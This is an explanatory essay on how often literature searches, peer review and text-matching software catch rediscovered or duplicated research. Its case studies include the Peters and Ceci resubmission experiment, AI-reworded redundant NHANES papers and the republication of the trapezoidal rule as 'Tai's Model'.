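# How reliably literature searches and peer review catch rediscovered ideas

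## Rediscovery, prior art and what an empty search tells you

Rediscovery means reaching a result without knowing that it is already public. *Prior art* is any earlier public work that contains the idea, whether in a journal, a book, a patent or a web page. The term comes from patent law but can be used in any field.

Researchers guard against rediscovery mostly by searching the literature. These searches often find nothing, which may mean that the idea is new or that the search missed earlier work containing it. Doctoral students choosing a topic, journal reviewers, patent examiners and people who have asked an AI system to search for them all have to judge which is more likely. They can calculate the odds with basic probability theory if they know how thorough the search was and how likely it was beforehand that someone had already had the idea, but both are hard to estimate.

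### What counts as rediscovery

Two works can contain the same idea for several reasons, some of which don't involve a poor search. In simultaneous discovery, two people reach a result at about the same time, before either could have found the other's work in a library. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) gives the example of a founding theorem of computational complexity, which Stephen Cook proved in Toronto in 1971 while Leonid Levin was reaching a roughly equivalent result in Moscow.

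Sometimes a result is both a simultaneous discovery and a rediscovery. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem classifying the maximal subgroups of the symmetric group (the group of all rearrangements of a set of objects). Whitty recounts that most of it was already in a book Camille Jordan published in 1870.

An author may also know about the earlier work. In a deliberate replication, a laboratory openly repeats a published experiment to see whether the result holds. In knowing duplication, someone repeats the work for another reason, such as a company wanting its own version. Plagiarism is taking an idea or text and hiding its source. It can look identical to rediscovery, since in both cases the later paper doesn't cite the earlier one. Telling them apart requires evidence about what the author had read.

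The word "public" in the definition matters too. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on the sociologist Robert K. Merton, recounts that many of the English scientist Henry Cavendish's findings were still unknown after his death and that other people made them again. Those people had not overlooked his findings, because the findings were not public.

Whether an earlier work contains an idea is often a matter of judgment. One well-known theorem equates the largest possible flow through a network with the capacity of its narrowest bottleneck. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported it in 1954, and Anton Kotzig independently reached a restricted version in a 1956 thesis. That same year, Claude Shannon and colleagues remarked that communication engineers seemed to have accepted the theorem without proof for some time. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a restricted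 version or an unwritten assumption means that a later proof isn't new.

### How often ideas recur

Sociologists have collected cases of repeated discovery for a century. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time, and concluded that inventions become inevitable once the preconditions are in place. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, went further, arguing that all discoveries are in principle "multiples", his word for those that several scientists make independently. On this view, discoveries with a single discoverer are the ones that need explaining. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, added that this hypothesis is itself a multiple. Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein were among the many who had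 come upon it, generally without taking it further.

The lists have grown slowly since. Merton had 264 cases. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that the largest later collection, by Dean Simonton, reached 1,434 after a decade of searching by hand.

Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of coincidences, however long, shows only that repetition is possible, and looks instead for studies that measure how often it happens. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Assuming the average project was half finished, Clancy estimates the risk per project at around 2.5%. A study of structural biology between 1999 and 2017 found that competing teams had worked on 2.9% of proteins. This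 study is more trustworthy than most because structural biologists deposit their models in a shared data bank before publication, so the record includes teams that lost the race. The figure for US patents is far lower. Even if all 1,329 formal disputes over who invented first between 1998 and 2014 involved independent invention, they would amount to about 0.02% of the patents concerned.

So repetition is common over a career but uncommon for any one project, though these figures mostly concern simultaneous discovery. Later rediscovery is harder to observe. Clancy notes that the people best able to repeat a discovery are also the most likely to hear of it and work on something else.

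### Where a repetition can come to light

The author has the first chance to catch a repetition, by searching the literature before or during the work. Peer reviewers, the specialists whom a journal, conference or funder asks to assess a paper or proposal, have the next chance. After publication, any reader may recognise the idea. Finding the prior art earlier saves more work. An author who finds it early can work on something else, but a reader who finds it after publication can only correct the record.

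Literature searches and peer review are less independent checks than they look. A reviewer trained in the author's field will probably know the same journals and use the same terms, and so miss a version of the idea that another community has described in different words.

People have long wanted better tools for avoiding duplicated research. In 1828 followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon complained, in a passage that Merton quotes, that without an official inventory of discoveries, isolated scientists risked repeating one another's experiments every day. In the 1960s Eugene Garfield built the Science Citation Index, which lets a reader start from an old paper and find the later ones that cite it. Garfield (2004) recalls in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton* that one of its stated goals was to prevent or identify unwitting duplication. He often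 found examples through bibliographic coupling, which means looking for papers that share references. This technique ignores wording, which helps when papers describe the same idea in different terms, but two communities that never read each other may not share references either.

### The chance that something is out there

A search's *recall* is the share of the relevant existing works that it finds. Its *precision* is the share of the works it returns that are relevant. If ten existing works contain an idea and a search returns 200 documents, including eight of those ten, its recall is 80% and its precision is 4%.

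Recall matters most for judging novelty, but poor precision can undo good recall, because somebody has to read those 200 documents and a tired reader may miss the relevant title.

The mathematics of an empty search is the same for papers as for wrecks. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, and two years of searching failed to locate the wreck. French investigators then asked a team of analysts to work out where it probably lay, given the failed searches. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, spread the probability over 75,000 possible positions. For each failed search, they multiplied the probability of each position by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to one.

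We need only two probabilities to model a literature search. Let *p* be the probability, before searching, that prior art exists, and let *r* be the search's recall, here meaning the probability that it finds the prior art if there is any.

- If prior art exists (probability *p*), the search comes back empty with probability 1 − *r*. The two together have probability *p*(1 − *r*).
- If no prior art exists (probability 1 − *p*), the search is bound to come back empty. This case keeps its full probability, 1 − *p*.

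The chance that prior art exists although the search found nothing is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

**p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)**

If half of 1,000 ideas have already been published (*p* = 0.5), a search with 80% recall finds 400 of the 500 old ideas and misses 100. It also returns nothing for the 500 new ideas, so 100 of the 600 empty searches, or about 17%, are wrong. With 40% recall, the search misses 300 old ideas, and 300 of the 800 empty searches, or 37.5%, are wrong. The table gives the results for other values.

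| Chance of prior art before the search | Recall 40% | Recall 80% | Recall 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 84% | 64% | 31% |

The bottom row covers ideas so natural that someone has very probably had them already. Even if an excellent search for such an idea finds nothing, there is still nearly a one-in-three chance that it is old.

Nobody can measure *p* as a frequency, because the history of an idea happens only once. Stone and colleagues had the same problem with a single crash, and used subjective probabilities agreed in discussion with the investigators. Clancy's arithmetic offers a rough estimate. If a researcher drops an idea and the chance that someone else publishes it is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. This suggests that an idea that has been within reach for twenty years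 has a 33–46% chance of already being in print. The estimate assumes a constant rate and treats all ideas alike. Clancy doubts both assumptions, and thinks that important ideas recur more often than ordinary ones.

Treating *r* as recall is also a simplification, though it is exact when there is only one earlier work to find. If two works contain the idea and the search has an independent 40% chance of finding each, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one, and one is enough to show that the idea is not new. In practice, the two may well be hard to find for the same reason, which would put the chance below 64%.

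### Why a second search may add little

A second search after an empty one helps only if it can find works that the first missed. If two searches each have 80% recall and their misses are unrelated, both will miss a given work only 4% of the time, and the 17% in the example falls to just under 4%. If the second search misses everything the first missed, the figure stays at 17%, even if the second search has high recall overall. Most real pairs of searches fall between these cases. A second search that finds a quarter of what the first missed lowers the figure from 17% to 13%.

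The value of a second search depends on its recall among the works that the first one missed. Repeating the same keywords in another database may find few of those works. Following citations or asking someone from a different discipline is more likely to find them.

The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how an empty search can mislead. In June and July 2009, two ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons on the plane's flight recorders and heard nothing. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, observes that this search appears to have passed over the crash site. The beacons had failed. More ships with more microphones would also have heard nothing, and each pass would have made the searchers more confident that the wreck was somewhere else. The successful search in 2011 used different technology and took a week. Welsh points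 out that its planners would not have found the plane if they had ruled out the area as already covered.

### When a repetition matters

A 17% chance that someone else had the idea first is tolerable for a student's first paper but much less so for an expensive experiment, so the effort put into searching should depend on how much a repetition would waste.

Rediscovery sometimes does little harm. Merton thought that fears of "wasteful duplication" were overdone. Independent discoverers confirm a result, although people have also arrived independently at the same error. They also make the result more likely to be noticed, since a published finding can be overlooked until somebody finds it again. Merton also warned that a funder who avoids overlap by paying only one team to work on a hard problem may end up with no solution. Jordan's theorem is a fair example of a useful rediscovery. The 1870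 version had been forgotten, but the 1979 version was used immediately, and within two years Peter Cameron had written an introductory survey that made its applications accessible to other mathematicians.

But this kind of confirmation works only once somebody notices that there are two results. Until then, the rediscoverer also misses what people learned from the first, including its known errors and limits. Merton conceded that duplication may well be wasteful on routine problems, which anyone who worked on them seriously could solve. Duplication can also harm patients, if the repeated work is a medical experiment, or competitors, if a patent office grants exclusive rights to something that was already public.

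### Misses that nobody noticed

All of this depends on *r*, which is unknown for most searches. Measuring it would require counting the prior art that searchers missed, but a miss can be counted only after somebody notices it. If readers have spotted five repetitions in a journal, the true number may be five or five hundred. Successes also go uncounted, because an author who finds the prior art in the first week drops the idea and leaves no record of having found it.

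The misses that come to light are also not a representative sample. Cameron suggests that mathematicians overlooked Jordan's theorem because it was of little use until they had a classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of group theory. Without that classification, probably nobody would have had reason to compare the two versions. Repetitions of minor ideas go unnoticed because no later result gives anyone a reason to compare them. The 1966 survey also leaves out undetected repetitions, because scientists could report only the rivals they had heard of.

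Automated counting has not removed the problem. Li and colleagues searched citation records for papers that displaced the same predecessor, in the way that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately recast Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s. They used the disruption index:

**D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)**

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. A high score means that later authors cite the paper but not its references. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) identifies a flaw in the index. When one co-discoverer cites another, later papers naturally cite both, which lowers the score and can hide the breakthrough that the index is supposed to reveal. Li and colleagues also group papers by a shared reference,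 so their count would miss a rediscoverer from another field who cites a different literature.

Specialists can estimate what they missed from the overlap between two independent searches, but few authors or reviewers search systematically enough to do this. A more direct test is to give a work whose prior art is already known to the people who would normally judge it, and see whether they recognise it.

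## Published psychology articles sent back to the journals that printed them

The psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took one article from each of 12 well-regarded American psychology journals and resubmitted it to the same journal 18 to 32 months after publication (*Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, 1982).

The resubmissions extended a literary hoax by the writer Chuck Ross, who had sent publishers and agents a novel by Jerzy Kosinski that won the US National Book Award in 1969. By Ross's account, which Garfield (1993) repeats in *Refereeing and Peer Review*, 13 agents and 14 publishers rejected it, including the book's original publisher.

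Peters and Ceci took psychology articles by researchers in prestigious departments and replaced the researchers' names with invented ones and their workplaces with fictitious institutions, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential. According to *Is Peer Review Truly Unbiased?* (2013), an All About Work blog post about the study, they also slightly changed the titles, abstracts and opening paragraphs but left the rest alone. All 12 journals rejected around 80% of submissions and gave reviewers the authors' names.

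Three of the 38 editors and reviewers who handled the manuscripts noticed that the work was already in print, which stopped three articles. The other nine went through review as new submissions, and the journals rejected eight. Sixteen of the 18 referees advised against publication, and the editors agreed with them. Many referees reported "serious methodological flaws".

Most readers did not recognise the articles, and most referees disagreed with the journal's earlier judgement of their quality. These findings are separate, since a referee who has never seen an article may still think it excellent, and newspapers and textbooks could report either one alone. The first finding is the one that matters for catching rediscoveries, because it concerns recognition.

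### From readers to articles

Three of the 38 readers (8%) recognized a resubmitted article, and this stopped three of the 12 articles (25%). The percentages differ because each article had just over three readers on average, and only one had to recognize it for it to be stopped.

If each reader has a chance *d* of recognising an article, and readers notice or fail to notice independently, the chance that at least one of *n* readers recognises it is:

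**1 − (1 − d)ⁿ**

With *d* = 3/38 and *n* = 38/12, the formula gives 23%, close to the 25% that Peters and Ceci observed. It also implies that a journal would need nine readers for a better than even chance of catching a repeat, and about 28 for a 90% chance. The actual numbers would be higher, because reviewers from the same specialty tend to miss the same papers.

Every manuscript in the experiment was a repeat, so the 25% is a direct estimate of the recall of peer review under these conditions. This implies that passing review is weak evidence that a paper is new. If 10% of submissions repeat published work, the formula for an empty search gives a share of 7.7% among those that pass.

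This was an easy test in most respects. Each manuscript went back to the journal that had printed it about two years before, with the journal's usual vocabulary and most of the text unchanged word for word. Someone who independently rediscovers a result will write it up differently, and may send it to a journal whose readers have never seen the original. On the other hand, reviewers in 1982 could not paste a suspicious sentence into a search engine. Changing the authors' names removed a useful clue, though a real rediscovery would also arrive under a different name.

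### What professors expected

The results surprised people who knew journals well. J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School described the experiment as a proposed study to 22 full professors, 14 of whom were editors or associate editors of prestigious journals, and asked them to predict the outcome. None had heard of the experiment. *Barriers to Scientific Contributions* (Armstrong, 1982) compares their average predictions with the results.

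| Outcome | Average prediction | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Articles recognised as already published | 66% | 25% |
| Reviewed articles that the journal rejected | 42% | 89% |
| Rejected articles turned down for adding "nothing new" | 46% | 0% |

The professors would have done better, on average, by answering 50% to everything.

The bottom row is the most relevant to novelty. A reviewer can forget a paper but remember what it found, and the professors evidently expected this to happen often. Yet none of the eight rejections was based on the finding already being known, although 16 referees had the chance to object that the journal had recently published the same thing. This is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, since a referee who thinks a method is seriously flawed has little reason to discuss whether the result is new.

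### Prestige or chance

Peters told Armstrong that *Science* and *American Psychologist* had both rejected the paper before *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* accepted it. That journal specialises in controversial papers and publishes responses alongside them. It printed this one with more than forty commentaries, followed by a reply from Peters and Ceci.

Much of the argument was about why the referees disliked articles that earlier referees had approved. Peters and Ceci considered several explanations and favoured bias against unknown authors and institutions. Armstrong agreed, but also set out the main alternative, that acceptance is largely luck. The journals normally accepted about 20% of submissions and accepted one of these nine (11%), a difference that is not statistically significant. If acceptance were random, with a 20% chance for each article, there would be a 44% chance that at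 most one of the nine was accepted.

Bias and luck would therefore produce much the same result. To tell them apart, Peters and Ceci would have needed a comparison group of articles sent back under invented names but with famous universities listed as the affiliations. Armstrong suggested repeating the experiment at journals that hide authors' identities from reviewers, where prestige could not influence the reviews.

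The two favourable referees had both read the same manuscript, which counts against pure luck. If referees worked in pairs and the two favourable reports had fallen at random among the 18, the chance of this would have been 1 in 17. So the referees were probably responding to something they could both see, in the article or on its title page. Armstrong suspected the title page, which gave a common male name, Wade Johnston, and a real institution, the University of North Dakota. Eight of nine Wharton colleagues picked that university as the most prestigious of the six institutions Peters and Ceci had used. But a journal rejected another unrecognised manuscript that also came from "North Dakota", so there is little evidence for this explanation.

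Rosalyn Yalow, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1977, was among those who defended the bias. *The Long and Thorny Road to Publication in Quality Journals* (Erren, 2007) quotes her commentary, in which she wrote that she was "in full sympathy with rejecting papers from unknown authors working in unknown institutions". She argued that a journal cannot tell whether a stranger has made up the data, whereas colleagues at a good institution have probably already checked an established scientist's work. This is a reasonable argument for asking an unknown author for more evidence, but it fits the rejections less well, because the referees objected to the methods, which had not changed since the journals first printed the articles.

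### Objections to the experiment

With three of 12 articles recognised, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 57%. The professors' guess of 66% is above that range, so it is fairly safe to conclude that reviewers recognised fewer repeats than experienced academics expected. The sample is too small to support a precise figure of 25%, and psychology journals may differ from those in other fields.

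Nobody outside the study could check it properly either. Some journals supplied information only on condition of confidentiality, so Peters and Ceci could not publish the titles, the referees' names or the reports. Armstrong asked how readers could be sure that the experiment had taken place. The published accounts also differ slightly. The catalogue summary of *Peer Review*, a magazine article by Ceci and Peters (1982), gives 13 resubmitted articles and nine rejections out of ten. This would put detection at 23%, which is not an important change, but the extra article is hard to trace without the data.

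Other critics objected to the deception. Editors and unpaid referees spent time on manuscripts that could never be published, without having agreed to take part in an experiment. The deception seems hard to avoid, because a referee who knows about the test will look for repeats.

It may also be unfair to expect referees to remember published articles, since no one reads everything in a journal and a referee normally assumes that an author has been honest about a manuscript's origins. But authors and funders who treat peer review as a check on novelty still need to know how often it catches repeats, however excusable the misses are. Of the reforms that Peters and Ceci proposed, Armstrong singled out structured guides for referees, open review and hiding authors' identities. These might well make reviews fairer, but they wouldn't help referees remember the literature.

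### One article sent to 602 journals

*Stress testing journals* (Cobey, Rice and colleagues, 2020), the main later resubmission study, was much larger but tested something different. In May 2018, the team sent 602 biomedical journals one article that team members had published in *Nature* the year before. About a third of the journals were subscription, a third were open access, and a third were presumed "predatory", meaning they were suspected of taking authors' fees without proper checks. *Nature* gave permission, an ethics board approved the deception, and about a month later the team told every journal the truth.

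They kept the real name of one author, David Moher. About half the journals received a plain Word manuscript, and the rest received the published pages in *Nature*'s layout.

Within the study period, 308 journals replied. Four accepted the article, all of them presumed predatory. Another 13 asked for revisions and 291 rejected it. Only 133 journals, 43% of those that replied and 22% of all those that received the article, rejected it without outside review because of duplication, plagiarism or a similar ethical concern. Among journals that replied, this rate was similar for presumed predatory journals (46%) and subscription journals (45%).

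Among the journals that replied, 54% of those sent the published pages in *Nature*'s layout gave an ethical reason for rejection, compared with 32% of those sent the Word version. The layout helped less than one might expect, since anyone who opened the published pages could see where they had come from.

Cobey and colleagues count only the 133 as having passed, which is probably too harsh. Another 118 journals said that the article, which was about predatory publishing, was outside their scope, and an editor who can see that from the title has no need to check whether the text is original. Some editors may also have spotted the duplication and sent a standard rejection anyway. The 43% is therefore best read as a minimum for the journals that replied. It is also not directly comparable with the 25% in psychology, because very few of these manuscripts reached outside referees and the study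 mostly tested editorial offices.

Some publishers received the article at several of their journals at once, which gave them a further clue, but few noticed. One large open-access publisher wrote to ask why it had received 17 copies of a paper that was already in print.

### What text-matching software catches

Editorial offices can now use text-matching programs such as iThenticate instead of relying on anyone's memory. These programs compare a manuscript with published papers and web pages, then report how much of the wording matches, both overall and for each source. Cobey and colleagues argue that routine screening would have caught their article immediately, though they note that the software can be expensive and that journals use it at different stages. Screening would very probably have caught the psychology articles too, because Peters and Ceci changed so little of the text.

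But the software matches wording, so it can't detect a result that someone else has reached and written up independently. It is also poor at detecting copied studies that have been reworded, and large language models have made rewording much easier.

In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) looked for repeated studies among papers based on NHANES, a US health and nutrition survey whose data anyone can download. These papers typically test whether one exposure, such as a diet score, is associated with one outcome, such as kidney disease. The team counted papers as redundant if they analysed the same exposure and outcome in the same national population, even if they used different survey years, slightly different age ranges or only one sex. They did not count studies of more specific groups, such as cancer survivors.

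Researchers searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for January 2021 to July 2025. They matched titles against lists of 217 exposures and 162 outcomes, then inspected the titles and abstracts of the remaining 3,465 papers by hand. Of these, 411 (12%) were redundant, covering 156 pairs of exposure and outcome. Six papers within a year covered the same pair, the oxidative balance score (a score for diet and lifestyle) and chronic kidney disease. The 411 include the first paper on each pair, so at most 255 repeated an earlier one from the same period.

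The number of redundant papers rose about 17-fold, from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the number of all NHANES papers only doubled, from 2,535 to 5,182. If authors picked their topics at random, twice as many papers would produce roughly four times as many coincidental overlaps. That leaves a large rise to explain, even though a multiple calculated from only 12 papers is imprecise.

Maupin and colleagues think the main explanation is paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts and sell places on the author list, now with the help of AI. The rise followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which fits this explanation. But the researchers concede that they cannot tell from the papers who wrote them or why. Some authors may have used AI to work in an unfamiliar field without knowing that others had already done the study. Those cases would be genuine rediscoveries, but nobody knows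 how many there are.

The journals' part is easier to judge, because in 67 cases a journal published a redundant paper on a pair it had already covered. *Frontiers in Nutrition* accounted for 29 of these cases and *Scientific Reports* for ten. This resembles what Peters and Ceci tested, except that the repeats were worded differently and were published.

These repetitions also lack the benefit Merton saw in independent discovery, because papers that analyse the same survey in the same way do not confirm one another. Three of the redundant papers reported that low vitamin D is associated with depression. A more careful analysis of NHANES data had found that the association disappears after accounting for diet quality and access to food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations between them and the careful one had two, so a reader who counted papers or citations would reach the wrong conclusion.

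Maupin and colleagues made three such papers of their own to see whether the usual checks could stop them. They had GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rewrite published papers from one heavily repeated pair and told them to avoid the original phrasing. They altered the survey years and the numbers, then corrected mistakes by hand. Each manuscript took about two hours. Excluding references, the overall similarity scores from iThenticate were 26%, 19% and 14%. No single source accounted for more than 5% of any manuscript, and the publisher Springer Nature says in its guidance that scores of 1% to 5% per source are generally not a sign of plagiarism.

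Maupin and colleagues tested only three manuscripts, too few to estimate a failure rate, and did not send them to editors or referees, who might have rejected them. The test does show that a low similarity score is poor evidence that a study is new. A copier whose manuscript fails the similarity check can also ask the model to reword it and try again.

Editors could search for the exposure and outcome instead of the wording, as Maupin and colleagues did to find the 411. This would still miss many repeats, because authors often submitted papers on the same pair at almost the same time, before any of them was public. Maupin and colleagues suggest that publishers share a register of submissions, so that an editor could see a competing manuscript still under review elsewhere.

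## A calculus rule published as a new medical method

In February 1994 the journal *Diabetes Care* published a paper describing the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in school calculus. The paper, *A mathematical model for the determination of total area under glucose tolerance* (Tai, 1994), called the rule "Tai's Model". Text-matching software would not have caught the repetition, because Tai described the rule in her own words.

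Mary Tai was a nutrition researcher in New York. Her paper concerned the glucose tolerance test, in which a person takes a dose of glucose and has their blood glucose measured several times over the next two hours. Plotted against time, the readings form a curve that rises and then falls. The area under the curve reflects both how high the glucose went and how long it stayed high, so researchers can compare patients using a single number.

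### The same sum under two names

Tai's method cuts the area into vertical strips, one for each gap between readings. It divides each strip into a rectangle and a triangle on top, then adds up the pieces. The trapezoidal rule uses the same strips but treats each as a single trapezoid, whose area is its width times the average of its two heights.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 90 mg/dL at the start, 150 after 30 minutes, 130 after 60 minutes and 100 after 120 minutes.

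| Minutes | Rectangle | Triangle | Tai's total | Trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 30 × 90 = 2,700 | ½ × 30 × 60 = 900 | 3,600 | 30 × (90 + 150)/2 = 3,600 |
| 30–60 | 30 × 130 = 3,900 | ½ × 30 × 20 = 300 | 4,200 | 30 × (150 + 130)/2 = 4,200 |
| 60–120 | 60 × 100 = 6,000 | ½ × 60 × 30 = 900 | 6,900 | 60 × (130 + 100)/2 = 6,900 |
| Whole test | | | **14,700** | **14,700** |

The totals agree for any set of readings. If a strip has width *w*, a lower side *a* and a higher side *b*, then:

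**wa + ½w(b − a) = ½w(a + b)**

The left side is Tai's rectangle and triangle, and the right side is the trapezoid.

Tai claimed two advantages over the formulas other researchers used. The first was that her model worked with unequal gaps between readings, "whereas other formulas only allow the same time interval". The trapezoidal rule also allows unequal gaps, as the example shows. The confusion may have come from a shortcut for equal gaps. A 2026 rat study, *A novel continuous-progression CKM model combined with multi-omics data integration*, uses this shortcut for readings taken every 30 minutes, adding the first and last readings to twice each of the others and multiplying the total by 15. Someone who had seen only the shortcut could easily think that the rule required equal gaps.

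The second was accuracy. Tai compared her totals with areas measured by counting squares on graph paper, and they agreed to within 0.4%. But if the plotted curve joins the readings with straight lines, both methods measure the same shape, and the comparison tests only the accuracy of the counting. Neither method can show how the patient's glucose changed between readings. In the example, if it had peaked at 170 after 45 minutes, an extra reading then would have raised the total by about 3%, to 15,150.

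Calculus textbooks cover this error. Straight lines cut off the top of a peak, so the rule underestimates the area there. For a smooth curve, taking readings twice as often reduces the error to about a quarter. A researcher who knew the method's usual name could have looked this up.

### The letters and Tai's reply

The journal had seven months to notice that the method was a known calculus rule. It received the paper on 18 February 1993 and accepted it on 23 September, according to the journal's page, which Dembadon reproduced years later in a forum thread, *Rectangle Method for approximating an integral has been rediscovered*.

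In October 1994 *Diabetes Care* printed four letters about the paper. In one, titled "Tai's Formula Is the Trapezoidal Rule", Jane Monaco and Randy Anderson also objected to Tai's treating the count of squares as the true area. Comments on Price's (2010) post about the paper, on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, include extracts from three of the letters. One correspondent called the model "nothing but a simple geometrical formula, well known for many years". Another wrote that the method "does not need a new name". In the third letter, the correspondents traced the rule back to Isaac Newton's time but admitted that they did not have the original reference.

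The historian Mathieu Ossendrijver reported in 2016 that Babylonian astronomers had used the trapezoidal rule before 50 BCE to calculate Jupiter's position.

Tai replied that she had worked out the method independently in 1981, during a session with her statistical adviser, and that "the concept behind it is obviously common sense". Her colleagues at the Obesity Research Center had been using it under the name "Tai's formula" and asked her to write it up so they could cite a published source. She saw her contribution as describing the concept in a way that other researchers could easily apply.

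Researchers do seem to have needed help calculating these areas, and a short guide to the trapezoidal rule would have been useful to them. Tai reported that other widely used formulas gave areas that were wrong "by a great margin". In a later paper in the same journal, *The use of areas under curves in diabetes research*, Allison, Paultre and colleagues (1995) wrote that many investigators were unclear about several issues, judging by recent articles. They reviewed questions as basic as how to calculate the area and whether to subtract the starting value.

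This justifies publishing an explanation, but not presenting the method as new. The mathematicians Stephan Garcia and Steven Miller objected that every calculus book already presents the rule in a form readers can easily apply. Price, who admitted unknowingly republishing other people's results, was more bothered that nobody seemed to have checked whether a method already existed.

Others have been kinder. The blog post *you can be a hero with a simple idea* (2010) concludes that an idea commonplace in one setting can be valuable in another. The writer Ben Orlin warned against contempt for someone trying to share what she had learned, and pointed out that academic publishing has few places for small contributions. This seems fair, since Tai's colleagues needed a reference for their methods sections and a research paper was the usual way to create one.

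It can also be surprisingly hard to find a source for something everybody knows, because authors stop citing where an idea came from once it becomes familiar enough. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation." *was trapezoid rule invented in 1994* (2011) describes a quick search by its mathematically trained author that failed to find the rule's earliest use.

### Thirty years of citations

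The letters did little to stop people citing the paper. According to comments on Price's post, Tai's paper had 137 citations on Google Scholar in December 2010, and the letter that named the trapezoidal rule had three. By March 2025 the paper had more than 500. That is about 0.7 citations a month before the blogs wrote about it and at least two a month afterwards.

Authors cite Tai's paper for different reasons, so the citation count doesn't support one commenter's joke that probably more than 500 people with PhDs were crediting Tai "as a founder of calculus, or something". Some later citations may come from people using the paper as an example of failed peer review. Another commenter noticed that many recent papers said they used the trapezoidal rule and then cited Tai for it. Those authors knew the standard name and perhaps just wanted a reference from a medical journal.

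Other authors do seem to have accepted Tai's claims. In *The relationship between heart rate variability and glucose clearance*, published thirty years after the letters, Nickel, Buresh and colleagues (2024) repeated the claim about unequal time intervals. They measured glucose at 0, 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and said they chose "Tai's Mathematical Model" because it allows different intervals. Their description of the calculation did not mention the trapezoidal rule.

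The arithmetic is correct under either name, so none of this makes their areas wrong. But the second name has made the literature harder to search. A 2024 mouse study, *Environmental Enrichment Prevents Gut Dysbiosis Progression and Enhances Glucose Metabolism*, used "Tai's formula" on readings at 0, 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. A 2025 rat study, *Mechanisms and Pathophysiological Significance of Insulin Resistance in Offspring*, used the same formula at the same five times but called it the trapezoidal rule. Someone searching for one name could miss the study that used the other, even though both are about glucose in rodents.

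### Vocabulary mismatch

*Vocabulary mismatch* means different communities describe the same idea in different words, so a search using one community's terms misses another's work. A diabetes researcher might search for "glucose tolerance" and "metabolic curve". A specialist in numerical analysis, the mathematics of approximate calculation, would write about "quadrature" or "numerical integration" without mentioning glucose.

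The problem also affects everyday language. For *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (1987), Furnas, Landauer and colleagues asked people to choose words for things in five settings where computer users have to name what they want. The chance that two people favoured the same term was below 20% in every setting and as low as 7% in some. They calculated that a system which recognised only its designer's favourite word for each thing would fail 80–90% of the time in many common situations.

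They recommended storing many alternative names. In a passage Durusau quotes on a blog about information retrieval, they reported that long lists of alternative names made searches three to five times as successful. A researcher can similarly try several synonyms. If each had an independent 20% chance of matching the author's term, four would give a better than even chance of a match, and 11 would give a chance above 90%. In practice it would take more, because the synonyms that occur to one person tend to come from one field.

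These figures don't estimate how often literature searches fail, because the participants chose words spontaneously. Scientists in the same field learn standard terms from the same textbooks, and a full-text search can match any word in a paper. Scientists in different fields have less shared training to correct the mismatch. AI interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, has its own parallel terms. Mathematicians can sometimes avoid the difficulty by searching for the statement of a problem instead of its keywords.

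Vocabulary only partly explains Tai's case. Calculus textbooks also use the phrase "area under a curve", so searching for it in a mathematics library would probably have turned up the rule. In a database of medical journals, the same search leads mostly to other medical papers. It is not clear whether Tai searched, or where. Someone who regards a method as common sense may not think to search for earlier work on it.

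Reviewers from the same field can have the same blind spot, so a reviewer's background can matter more than the number of reviewers. As an invented example, suppose a journal uses three diabetes specialists, each with an independent 5% chance of recognising the rule. The chance that at least one does is 14%. Adding a fourth diabetes specialist raises this to only 19%, while replacing one of the three with a statistician who has a 95% chance raises it to about 95%.

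Someone who knows an idea can catch its repetition only if they also know that an author is claiming it as new. Tai's statistical adviser had presumably heard of the trapezoidal rule, but had no obvious reason in 1981 to expect that the calculation would appear 13 years later as a new model.

### Literatures that never meet

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, studied a related problem. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), he argued that two published findings can together imply a third that nobody has noticed, because no one has read both.

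Swanson's example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. One group of papers reported that patients with Raynaud's tended to have thicker blood, platelets that clumped more readily and blood vessels that constricted too easily. Another group reported that dietary fish oil thinned blood, reduced clumping and relaxed blood vessels. Swanson combined these findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. The two groups of papers rarely cited each other, and he found no earlier article that had made the connection. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah later tested the idea in a small controlled trial, published in 1989. They found that fish oil delayed the narrowing of blood vessels in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but did not help the other patients.

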